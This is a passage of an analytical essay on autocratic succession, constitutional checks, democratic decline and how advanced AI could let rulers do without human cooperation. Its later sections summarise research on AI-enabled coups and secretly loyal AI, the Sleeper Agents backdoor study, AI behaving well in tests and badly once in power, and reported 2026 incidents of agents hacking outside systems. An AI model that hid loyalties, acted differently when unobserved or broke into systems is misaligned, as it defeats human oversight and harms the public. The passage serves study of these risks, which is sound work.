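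Leaders can matter in some autocracies even if few of them deserve the credit they receive, but the main difficulty in choosing a good ruler is recognising one. Jones and Olken put the normal yearly variation in growth at about 6 percentage points. If good and bad years come independently, luck alone makes a five-year average vary by about 2.7 points, more than the 2.1 points that a clearly better autocrat adds, so a mediocre ruler could easily look as capable as Lee Kuan Yew.

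### The problem of succession

A good ruler eventually dies or becomes too ill to govern. The four Roman emperors from Nerva to Antoninus Pius adopted able adults as their heirs, and historians usually count them and Marcus Aurelius among the best emperors. None of the four had a living son to succeed him. Marcus left the empire to his son Commodus, who ruled violently and was murdered.

If each good ruler has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance that five successors in a row are good is about 33%. Voters in a democracy can replace a bad successor after a few years, but where nobody can remove the ruler, one bad successor may be enough to undo everything the good rulers achieved.

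Rulers also have reasons to avoid preparing for the handover. A capable heir with his own following is a potential rival, but without a clear heir, ambitious colleagues may fight over the succession. Hereditary rules reduce this conflict. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found that European monarchs were less likely to be overthrown where the eldest son inherited, probably because the heir could wait for his turn. But inheritance by birth order can also give power to an incompetent or tyrannical son.

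Svolik describes how Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, prepared his eldest son, Basil, to succeed him. Basil died in a car accident in 1994, so Hafez called back his younger son Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and spent his last years removing possible challengers. Bashar took over in 2000. His forces shot at people who protested against him in 2011, and hundreds of thousands died in the war that followed.

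Some autocracies manage succession better. Singapore has changed prime minister peacefully three times, starting when Lee Kuan Yew stepped down in 1990, and a strong ruling party arranged each handover. But no ruler can fully control what a successor does, and a successor could abandon even a good ruler's plans. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to continue his dictatorship in Spain, but within three years of Franco's death the new king had helped to turn the country into a democracy.

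### AI companies that promised to bind themselves

Some founders of AI companies have made a similar argument about themselves. They expected that somebody would build very powerful AI and thought it would be safer if careful people built it first, under rules that would stop them from misusing it.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so that its researchers could pursue the public good without having to make money for investors. It soon needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could accept investment, but capped investors' profits and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

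The board used its authority in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the formal right to choose the leader, but in practice the employees and Microsoft behaved more like the winning coalition. The employees' revolt checked a small group of directors who had explained very little, but it also made it doubtful that a later board would dare to dismiss a chief executive.

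Outside institutions have since had more influence over OpenAI. In December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, then dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint the directors, but investors' profits are no longer capped.

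Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. In January 2026, a federal judge decided that a jury should hear his claims. Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose, so enforcement falls to state officials or to people with a special connection to the charity, who may have interests of their own.

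Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can appoint most of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic also promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change can be defended as responsible, because a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals overtake it. But it also removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when rivals are most tempted to cut corners.

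Both companies have nevertheless paused some work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, until 28 August. It had also stopped some other training for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier training for several weeks.

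In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

Pauses like these take time and cost money, so the companies' promises of restraint are not empty. But most of the pauses followed failures, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), including independent evaluators inside companies and coordination between rivals. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. A company's promises are easier to trust when outsiders can see what it is doing, but the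 company still makes the final decision unless they can also stop it.

### Asking how to remove bad rulers

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) for replacing the question "Who should rule?" with the question of how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought almost any answer to the first question, such as the wise, the workers or the good, encourages people to give those rulers too much power. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed.

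His question avoids several of the difficulties above. People do not have to recognise a good ruler in advance if they can dismiss a bad one later, and a poor successor lasts only until the next election. The question also does not rule out every singleton, since a democratic world republic could hold elections. If those elections failed, however, people would have no foreign country to flee to.

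One reply is that voters may remove a bad ruler too late. They can reverse a bad tax law, but not a nuclear war, or the destruction of civilisation if some future invention let a few people cause it. This is a good reason to limit what rulers can do while in power, and Popper's question covers such limits. It is a weaker reason to trust a single ruler, who could also make an irreversible mistake.

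Another objection is that somebody still has to decide which rulers are bad. If a rich minority or a biased court controls that decision, the question "Who should rule?" applies to them too. The Swedish evidence also suggests that neglecting selection would be a mistake, because a country can choose able politicians and keep the power to dismiss them.

### A benevolent AI as the ruler

An AI might seem to avoid the usual weaknesses of human rulers. It would not grow old, so it might never need a successor. It could enforce its decisions without bribing generals. Its makers could test copies of it in thousands of situations before giving it power. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice, because it would guarantee only security or a few other basic conditions.

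In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests, while admitting deep uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. *All Watched Over*, which recounts this suggestion, compares it to a parent who looks after children and decides how to reward or punish them. People in that position could be very comfortable and still depend on a kindly master.

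Giving control to a benevolent AI would still require people to choose a trustworthy developer, because somebody would have to train the AI and decide what counts as benevolent. 80,000 Hours warns that developers might be able to make a system secretly loyal to themselves, and that others could find this hard to detect. A system might also behave well in every test and badly once it had real power, because no test can fully reproduce a situation in which nobody can switch it off. If the AI did not need human support, people could not restrain it by withdrawing that support.

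*All Watched Over* argues that even a model with an excellent personality cannot replace the democratic process. It credits the success of the United States over 250 years to checks and balances, since not all of its presidents have been virtuous or brilliant. But slavery continued under those checks for more than seventy years, so institutions that restrain rulers do not guarantee good decisions. A defender of rule by such a model could reasonably hope that it would have ended slavery sooner.

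That defence depends on the AI having the right values from the start. A more modest version would give the AI a narrow task, such as detecting banned weapons, and let people change its instructions or shut it down. That system would meet Popper's standard, but the people who could shut it down would be the real rulers, and someone would have to be able to remove them too.

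## How constitutions divide power and how leaders get round them

If the people who can shut down a ruler become the real rulers, putting another guardian above them only repeats the problem. Many constitutions avoid an endless chain by letting a president, a parliament and the courts block one another, with none above the others.

### Madison's means and motives

James Madison argued in *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, that the officials in each branch of government need both the "constitutional means" and the "personal motives" to resist the others. For example, if Congress passes a bill that strips the president of powers, he can veto it. His motive is ambition, since he would matter less with a weaker office.

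Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." This approach does not require officials to love liberty, and he thought that only a government of angels would need no controls. He also wanted each branch to depend as little as possible on the others for its pay. The American constitution forbids Congress to reduce judges' pay while they are in office, because a judge whose salary Congress could cut would not really be independent.

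Madison assumed that officials would identify with their own branch. Political parties weaken that loyalty, because a member of Congress may gain more when a president from the same party succeeds than from the power of Congress. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that the branches compete when different parties control them and mostly cooperate when one party controls both.

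The United States in 2025 fits their argument. The president's party held both houses of Congress, and Congress kept all its formal powers. Yet Nord and colleagues report that the V-Dem score for how well the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in over a century. Congress could still have resisted, so the most likely explanation is that most of its majority had no motive to do so.

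### When a second body protects voters

Persson, Roland and Tabellini put part of Madison's argument into mathematical form. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997), they conclude that dividing power protects voters if the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and both must agree on policy. In a companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), they warn that a badly designed division can do harm by creating a "common pool" problem, in which several people draw on a shared resource and each ignores the resulting loss to the others.

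An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. A treasury receives 100 a year, and officials value money received next year at 80% of the same amount now. Voters dismiss anyone who takes more than a tolerated amount, *r*. A single ruler can seize all 100 and lose office, or take *r* every year and stay. Staying is worth *r* + 0.8*r* + 0.64*r* and so on, or 5*r* in total. Voters therefore have to tolerate the loss of 20 a year, which makes staying worth 100, or the ruler will empty the treasury.

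The public loses more if a president and a parliament can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent. If each normally takes *r* a year, either can instead seize the 100 − *r* left after the other's share today. To prevent this, 5*r* must be at least 100 − *r*, so *r* is about 16.7 and the public loses 33.3 a year, two-thirds more than under a single ruler. Each body has less to lose by raiding the treasury because it receives only part of what officials take in future years.

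If the president and parliament must both consent, neither can raid the 100 alone. But if they can agree to split it, they act like a single ruler and the public again loses 20. Such a deal is harder when their interests are opposed. Suppose parliament sets the total budget and the president then decides how to spend it. The president would like a large surplus for his friends and might promise parliament a share, but nothing forces him to keep his promise once parliament has approved the money. Members who value their seats therefore do better to refuse and win re-election, and the public's loss can fall close to zero.

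Persson and colleagues add that having two bodies can help voters learn what officials would prefer to hide. Each has a reason to expose the other's waste, as the two parties in the printers' union did.

Requiring joint consent also blocks useful decisions. In autumn 2025 a dispute over spending closed much of the American federal government for 43 days. The political scientist Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that such deadlocks are dangerous where voters elect the president and the legislature separately. Both can claim to speak for the people, and a frustrated president may decide to govern without the legislature.

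### Why a ruler can wrong one group at a time

A court's ruling or a parliament's vote restrains a ruler only if enough people act on it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler who wrongs one group can survive its anger, but not the anger of several groups at once.

In this example, whose figures are illustrative and not Weingast's, groups A and B each have 10 units of wealth. The ruler seizes 3 from A. B has lost nothing yet, but expects to lose 2 later if the ruler gets away with it. Resisting costs each group that tries it 1 unit, and it works only if both groups resist. The ruler then falls and A recovers its property. A's final wealth comes first in each cell.

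| | B accepts | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 7, 8 | 7, 7 |
| A resists | 6, 8 | 9, 9 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither group can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If both accept, a group that resisted by itself would lose 1 and gain nothing, so both keep accepting. If both resist, A's payoff would fall from 9 to 7 if it alone accepted, and B's would fall from 9 to 8 if it alone did, so both keep resisting. In another equilibrium, A resists at random half the time and B a third of the time, but a slight change in expectations leads both groups to accept or both to resist.

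The same citizens, with the same interests, may therefore tolerate a tyrant or overthrow him, depending on whether they expect one another to resist. A will resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will join in. B has less at stake, so it will resist only if it thinks the chance of A joining in is more than one in two.

The ruler can also buy B off. If he gives B 1.5 of the 3 units he took, B ends up with 9.5 by accepting and 9 by resisting, so B accepts and A loses its support. This works only if B expects to lose little later. If B expected to lose 4 units, the ruler would have to pay it more than the 3 he took.

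Weingast argues that a constitution helps by setting a limit on the ruler that all groups recognise. Without such a limit, one group may call a ruler's seizure theft while another calls it a lawful tax. If both have agreed in advance that taxes need parliament's approval, each can see when the ruler has exceeded the limit and can expect the other to see it too. The limit is then self-enforcing, because a ruler who expects everyone to resist has a selfish reason to respect it.

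Officials face a similar problem when a ruler orders them to break the law. An official who refuses alone may lose his job or his life, but a ruler can hardly punish everyone if they all refuse. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that widely known human rights laws can give officials a shared expectation of what the others will do. On this view, publicising a law can change how a government behaves even if no court enforces it.

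South Korea came close to a test of both ideas. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a majority of the assembly end martial law. Crowds gathered outside, many of the soldiers held back, and the 190 members who got into the chamber voted unanimously to end it. Yoon gave way about six hours after his declaration, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Everybody knew that defying the vote would breach the constitution, although it probably also mattered that many Koreans remembered living under military rule.

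Citizens who dislike the other side more than they fear the ruler may not defend constitutional limits on the ruler's power. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between fictional candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. Those candidates lost only about a tenth of their votes. That loss can decide a close election but would make little difference in a safe district.

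### How elites buy back lost power

Even a constitutional limit that everyone recognises may have little effect on who gets their way. A law can grant formal power, such as the vote, while actual power still comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models what happens when an elite loses formal power but can spend money to gain actual power. In this model, whoever wins a round chooses both the economic rules and the next political regime, unlike in Acemoglu and Robinson's later model of the contest between state and society.

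A small elite has a stronger incentive to spend. Suppose that holding down wages takes 1 unit from each of 1,000 workers and splits the total equally among ten landowners, so each landowner gains 100. A worker who pays for a campaign against this bears the whole cost but would gain only 1, so most workers leave the effort to others. In the model, citizens spend nothing and rely on their votes and occasional protests.

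Let each of *M* members of the elite spend *θ* (theta), with each unit of spending producing *φ* (phi) units of power. Democracy gives citizens an advantage of *η* (eta). The elite's chance of controlling economic policy in a democracy is then

*p* = *F*(*φMθ* − *η*)

where *F* is a function that turns the elite's lead into a probability. In a dictatorship, *η* drops out. Members of the elite go on spending until one more unit would bring them no more than it costs. In the basic model, this happens at the same lead in both regimes, so in a democracy each member spends *η*/(*φM*) more. If the vote is worth 10 units of power to the workers, and each unit of money buys one unit of power, the ten landowners each spend one extra unit. The vote then has no effect on who sets wages.

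Strengthening democracy a little (a larger *η*) can backfire, because the elite then has more to lose from democracy, fights harder to avoid it and succeeds more often. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe a "captured democracy", which can arise when abolishing elections is harder than influencing policy. Elections continue, but the elite gets its preferred economic rules even more often than it would under a dictatorship.

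The main example is the American South. After the Civil War, former slaves gained freedom and the right to vote. Landowners responded with violence and intimidation, restricted workers' freedom to move, and eventually took the vote away from most black citizens. Large plantations with badly paid workers lasted until the mid-twentieth century.

However, an elite can cancel a reform completely only if two strong assumptions hold. Money must buy power as easily in a democracy as in a dictatorship, and each extra unit of power must cost the same as the last. Acemoglu and Robinson find that if either assumption fails, the elite regains only part of the power it lost. Most reforms should therefore shift some power away from the elite.

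According to the model, reforms have the most effect when the citizens' advantage is so large that the elite stops trying to offset it, or when the reform makes money and force less effective, for instance by preventing local violence or the capture of parties. They also have more effect when they come with economic changes that leave the elite less to fight for. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the South with England after 1688, where Parliament gained power over the king while trading monopolies and other privileges ended.

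The South's later history is evidence that formal rights matter when someone enforces them. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests and let federal officials register voters. In Mississippi, the share of black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% within three years. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found in *Valuing the Vote* (2014) that after literacy tests ended, state governments directed more money to counties with larger black populations. But these rights were enforced by the federal government, which the South's landowners did not control. If an elite captures the national government, there is no higher authority to enforce rights against it.

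### How presidents outstay their terms

Term limits are a good test of constitutional rules because violations are easy to see. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final permitted term expired between 2000 and 2018. They found 60 attempts to get round the limit, of which 40 succeeded.

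Versteeg and colleagues report that about a third of presidents tried, which implies a total smaller than 234, since 60 is only 26% of 234. The share rises to about half when they leave out the strongest democracies. Leaders who first came to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts.

No president in the study simply ignored the constitution. The table gives the main method in each attempt.

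| Main method | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | About 40% failed |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | One failed |
| Installing a loyal successor | 6 | Two-thirds failed |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | None failed |
| Delaying elections | 3 | About a third failed |

China's leaders amended the constitution in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could stay on as president, even though hardly anyone could have stopped him. The same government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech and has never amended it. This contrast supports Weingast's idea that clear rules constrain rulers more than vague ones. It also suggests that the constraint is weaker when a ruler can amend the constitution, because he can remove a clear rule instead of violating it.

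Courts rarely stopped presidents from staying beyond their term limits. In Versteeg and colleagues' data, only Colombia's Constitutional Court succeeded, when it prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful evasions. Most failed attempts met broad popular resistance, often from coalitions of parties, unions, students and clergy. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned down the parliament building. Attempts to amend the constitution may fail relatively often because a public vote gives opponents something to organise around, whereas a court can announce a new interpretation overnight.

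Later attempts to get round constitutional limits have had mixed results. In 2021 the ruling party in El Salvador's legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional court. Their replacements ruled that President Nayib Bukele could stand again despite a ban on consecutive terms, and in 2025 the legislature abolished term limits. In Senegal, President Macky Sall tried to postpone the election of February 2024, but the Constitutional Council ruled against him amid large protests, and an opposition candidate won in March.

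The two-thirds success rate overstates how weak term limits are, because presidents who expect to fail mostly don't try. In about three-quarters of the 234 cases, the president made no serious attempt to evade the limit. But many of those presidents led stable democracies, where other safeguards might have removed them anyway.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, suggest that a ban on consecutive terms may work better than a lifetime limit. A president who can return later has less reason to fight the rule, and rivals can gain strength in the meantime. But the ban disperses power only if the president gives up control while out of office. Russia had such a ban when Vladimir Putin stepped aside in 2008. He became prime minister, kept control through his chosen successor, Dmitry Medvedev, and returned as president in 2012.

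### How much democracy has declined

Counting evasions captures only one way of weakening democracy. V-Dem's experts rate many others, and Nord and colleagues conclude that 44 countries were autocratising in 2025, meaning that their democratic qualities were in lasting decline, while 18 were democratising. In 2005, 12 were autocratising and 27 were democratising. The countries in decline now contain 41% of the world's people.

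The size of the fall in liberal democracy depends heavily on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the average on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, has fallen by 10% from its peak of 0.41 in 2012. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30% since 2003 and is back to its 1978 level. Weighted by economic output, it has fallen by more than 36% since 2000. The decline has therefore been much larger in countries with many people or large economies than in the typical country.

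Autocratising governments attack the press more often than they attack elections. Freedom of expression was deteriorating in 44 countries, twice as many as those where the quality of elections was. Among autocratising governments, 32 had increased media censorship and 30 had increased repression of civil society. Both tactics make it harder for citizens to learn that others are also ready to resist. By Weingast's reasoning, this protects a ruler even if elections continue.

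Nord and colleagues report that the electoral parts of American democracy stayed stable in 2025, but the V-Dem Institute explains that its experts score those indicators only in years with national elections. The midterm elections of November 2026 will give the first chance to see whether they have changed.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng doubt that democracy has declined worldwide as much as expert ratings suggest. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they used indicators that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists governments imprison. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become stricter or been influenced by gloomy news coverage. Little and Meng do not deny that some countries have become less democratic.

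V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the objective indicators miss much of what modern autocrats do. For example, a government whose allies buy up the newspapers may not need to jail journalists, and a ruling party can lose even an unfair election. They also found little evidence that experts had grown more pessimistic.

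The reply is convincing about what the objective measures leave out, but the expert ratings could still be wrong. If many governments had gained a large unfair advantage, they should lose elections less often, unless they had also become less popular. Both sides agree that there has been decline in some countries but disagree about how widespread it is. Both articles appeared before the sharp fall in the American score.

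### Countries that reversed a decline

Declines in democracy can be reversed. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and other V-Dem researchers identified 102 "U-turns" since 1900, in which a country began to democratise soon after a period of decline. About half of all declines ended this way, as did 73% of those in the past thirty years. In nine out of ten U-turns, democracy returned to at least its earlier level.

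Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr are less optimistic. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), they followed recent recoveries for longer and found that in most of them a new decline began within about five years. The two findings are compatible, because a country can regain its old score and then lose it again. Together they suggest that many countries move back and forth between decline and recovery, rather than sliding steadily into autocracy or returning to stable democracy.

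Nord and colleagues' latest report classes Brazil as one of ten countries making a U-turn. *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026*, a post on a constitutional law blog, accepts that description with qualifications. President Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting to stay in power. According to testimony at his trial, the heads of the army and air force had refused to take part, while the head of the navy had offered his support. Recovery depended on voters, judges and commanders, and the outcome might have been different if one or two officers had chosen differently.

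Poland's recovery has been slower. A coalition of opposition parties won the 2023 election after the governing party had spent eight years bringing much of the judiciary under its influence. But presidents allied with that party could veto the new government's laws, and judges appointed under the old rules remained in their posts. The requirement for joint consent, which is meant to stop a government from seizing power, also slowed efforts to undo the earlier damage.

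It is therefore easier to resist early than to repair the damage later. The political scientist Carolina Plescia lists strong institutions, non-violent protest and, above all, early action as the main elements of a successful defence. But at first each step may look too small to justify a protest, and by the time everyone agrees that the ruler has gone too far, he may control the courts and the television stations.

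### Private companies and the Google case

Constitutions mostly restrain governments. The American guarantee of free speech, for example, does not stop a private employer from firing a worker for his opinions. The main legal check on the power of large companies is competition law.

The case against Google's search engine shows how long this check can take. The US Justice Department and eleven states sued in October 2020. Google handled about 90% of American searches and paid Apple and other companies more than $26 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine on their devices. The trial began in September 2023, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

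In September 2025, Judge Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. But he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser and let it go on paying for default placement. He gave weight to the new competition that search engines faced from AI chatbots. Google appealed in January 2026, more than five years after the case began.

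The case shows that a court can rule against one of the world's richest companies and order it to change its business. However, Google kept the profits it made in the meantime, and its rivals could not recover the time they lost. American law also punishes only the methods a firm uses to gain or keep a monopoly, so a company that wins 90% of a market simply by being better has done nothing illegal, however many people come to depend on it. Even a successful case gives users and employees no say in how the company is run.

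### War, foreign policy and emergencies

Without a world government, a court order may achieve nothing against a great power. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia continued. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force, but Russia is one of five states that can veto its decisions. In Madison's terms, the veto gives these five the means to defend themselves against the Council. Other states have little protection from the five except alliances, which have often failed.

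Domestic checks are also weaker in foreign policy. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Congress last used it in 1942. Presidents have ordered many military operations since then, some with looser forms of congressional approval and some with none. Once troops are fighting, members of Congress risk looking disloyal to the troops if they vote to cut off funds.

Emergencies weaken the requirement for joint consent within a country too. An executive that normally needs permission can act first, and its opponents then have to gather enough votes to stop it. Germany's government suspended civil liberties by decree after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell.

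The rules for ending an emergency matter as much as those for declaring one. In the United States, Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the decision, so in practice ending one against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. An emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, which he can do alone. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one that Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

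South Africa's constitution instead requires the government to win votes in parliament to keep its emergency powers. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60% of the members.

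## What advanced AI changes when rulers need fewer people

A parliament can vote to end a state of emergency, but the vote achieves little if soldiers and officials keep obeying the president. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to fight, run offices and do the work that funds both, and those people can refuse. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, observed that a tyrant has no eyes or hands to use against his subjects except the ones they lend him. This dependence limits power by default, since nobody designed it to do so. If AI does these people's work, rulers could manage without them.

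### How refusal restrains rulers

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. Workers then began a general strike that cut off power and transport, many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think non-violent campaigns do better largely because they attract more people, which makes soldiers and officials more likely to change sides. But organisers may also have chosen peaceful methods where the regime was already weak.

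Orders are often carried out even when a few people refuse. In 1989 a Chinese general would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the country's leaders found other commanders who would. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of fifty officers, each with an independent 95% chance of obeying. The chance that nobody refuses is about 8%. If five people with machines can carry out the same order, that chance rises to about 77%. Real officers watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all, but the ruler would still have fewer people to win over.

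A million copies of one AI model would count as a single actor, because whatever made one copy obey would probably make the others obey too. That could help a ruler, but if the model reliably refused unlawful orders, he could not look for a copy that would obey, whereas China's leaders could look for more willing generals. Much therefore depends on who decides what the model will refuse to do.

### A seizure of power by a small group

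Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the most sudden way of losing this check in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They imagine AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons research and hacking. It could help heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies to seize power in three ways:

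- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could make systems secretly loyal to one person or group, while the systems appeared to serve the public.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

In one of their scenarios, nobody needs to be planning a coup at the start. A country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Years later, some of the robots carry out an illegal order.

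Forethought does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. But a determined leader may overcome this pressure, especially in a crisis. All three routes require AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and the two that involve loyalty also require governments or armies to rely on it for important work.

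In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. However, the researchers had trained it in deliberately, and it was far simpler than loyalty to a would-be dictator.

A ruler with robot soldiers would still need people to repair them, run power stations and import spare parts. Replacing these people would take robots that can do most physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1, but accepts that robots cannot yet match people at every task. Until they can, AI might reduce the number of people a ruler needs from hundreds of thousands to thousands, which would still leave many who could refuse to cooperate.

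If AI did replace nearly everyone, a coup's supporters would become expendable. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition could shrink to almost nobody. Generals and ministers who foresee this have a strong reason to refuse to cooperate while the ruler still needs them. But a proposal to automate one supply depot or one tax office looks like a way to save money, so they may not recognise when refusing would still work.

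### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if nobody tried to seize it. They think economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens.

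In their account, competition drives the process. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that replaces them with cheaper and faster AI. Workers whom nobody needs cannot gain much by striking. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and give more weight to what those companies want. The companies can then spend money on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes the next step in the process easier.

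People might grow richer while losing much of their agency. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If output grows tenfold and wages fall to a tenth of output, workers receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before. But their share of income has fallen from 60% to 10%, so businesses have much less reason to make what workers want, and politicians have less reason to fear a strike.

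One objection is that people would still have votes, could own shares in AI companies, and might have capable AI advisers to warn them about what was happening and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that formal power is not enough. Governments respect elections partly because they would struggle to rule an uncooperative population, and an adviser can tell people that they are losing this leverage without being able to restore it.

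Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish handing decisions to AI from permanently losing control. People who can still replace a system or reverse a decision have delegated power without giving it up. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore also needs a reason why people could not take their decisions back. Competition is a plausible one, since a country that returned to human administrators might fall behind its rivals. But countries already accept some competitive disadvantages, for example by banning child labour, and they can sometimes agree to accept them together.

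Kulveit and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not test how fast people's influence would decline. AI has started to do some of the work they describe, but this does not show that people have lost political influence as a result.

### Whether AI revenue could work like oil revenue

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare future states with countries that depend on oil revenue. Most governments have a selfish reason to educate people and keep them healthy, because productive workers pay more tax. In rich countries, taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in about half of government revenue. A government that sells oil needs few productive workers. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have equally little reason to invest in people.

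Oil states are a useful comparison because they have existed for decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and kept far more of the revenue.

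If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money from AI. When private companies keep most of it, they gain lobbying power, and the government still has to tax them. The leaders of a government that owns the AI can pay for an army and a police force without asking anyone.

The institutions a country has before it grows rich also matter. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund under parliamentary control. Kuwait's ruling family also shares oil wealth widely, through free healthcare and education and help with housing. But Kuwait's citizens could not stop the emir from dissolving the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspending parts of the constitution for up to four years.

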